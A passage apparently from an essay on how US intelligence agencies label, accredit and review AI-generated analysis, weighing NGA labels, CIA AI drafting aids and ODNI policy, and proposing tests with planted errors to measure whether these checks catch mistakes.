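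The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, labels its AI-generated products. According to Breaking Defense, the label reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the NGA said that no humans take part in making these products. With a similar label on the ship report, officers would have known immediately that it was machine-generated, which officials later had to investigate to find out. But the label doesn't distinguish a finding that is 99 per cent likely from one that is 60 per cent likely, and readers may stop noticing it if most products eventually carry it.

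The NGA has also tried to check the models themselves. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes a pilot programme meant to set a government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are. Accreditation can keep bad models out of use, but it can't identify which 20 of a good model's 1,000 findings are wrong, or correct an old target record that an accredited model relied on.

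The CIA expects AI to help check its analysis. Defense One (2026) reported in April that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards. A model could probably spot a missing confidence level or an unsourced claim. It would be less reliable at spotting a false assumption that a similar model had put into the draft, because models often share errors.

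Other rules mainly assign responsibility. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards* summarises a US law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to keep AI policies up to date and follow rules on matters such as documentation and audits. ODNI's *ICD 505* tells the director to appoint a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that in March 2026 ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards, with the stated aim of speeding up adoption. Fast adoption is compatible with good checking if the standards make checks easier to run, but officials judged on how quickly they adopt AI have little reason to slow down.

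There is little evidence that any of these rules reduces errors. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* reports Ellis as saying that CIA analysts are still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-assisted findings. The ship report is discouraging because it circulated more than a year after ICS 206-01 appeared, and its readers apparently couldn't see that AI had helped write it. But it isn't clear whether the standard applied, because the chatbot had mixed open-source information with secret intercepts. A single failure also doesn't show how many others the standard may have prevented.

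An agency could test its rules by planting known errors in practice reports and sending those reports through its normal reviews. Some reports would carry the new labels, citations and probability fields, and others would not. The agency could then measure how many errors reached a decision-maker in each group, how many sound findings the reviewers stopped, and how long the checks took.
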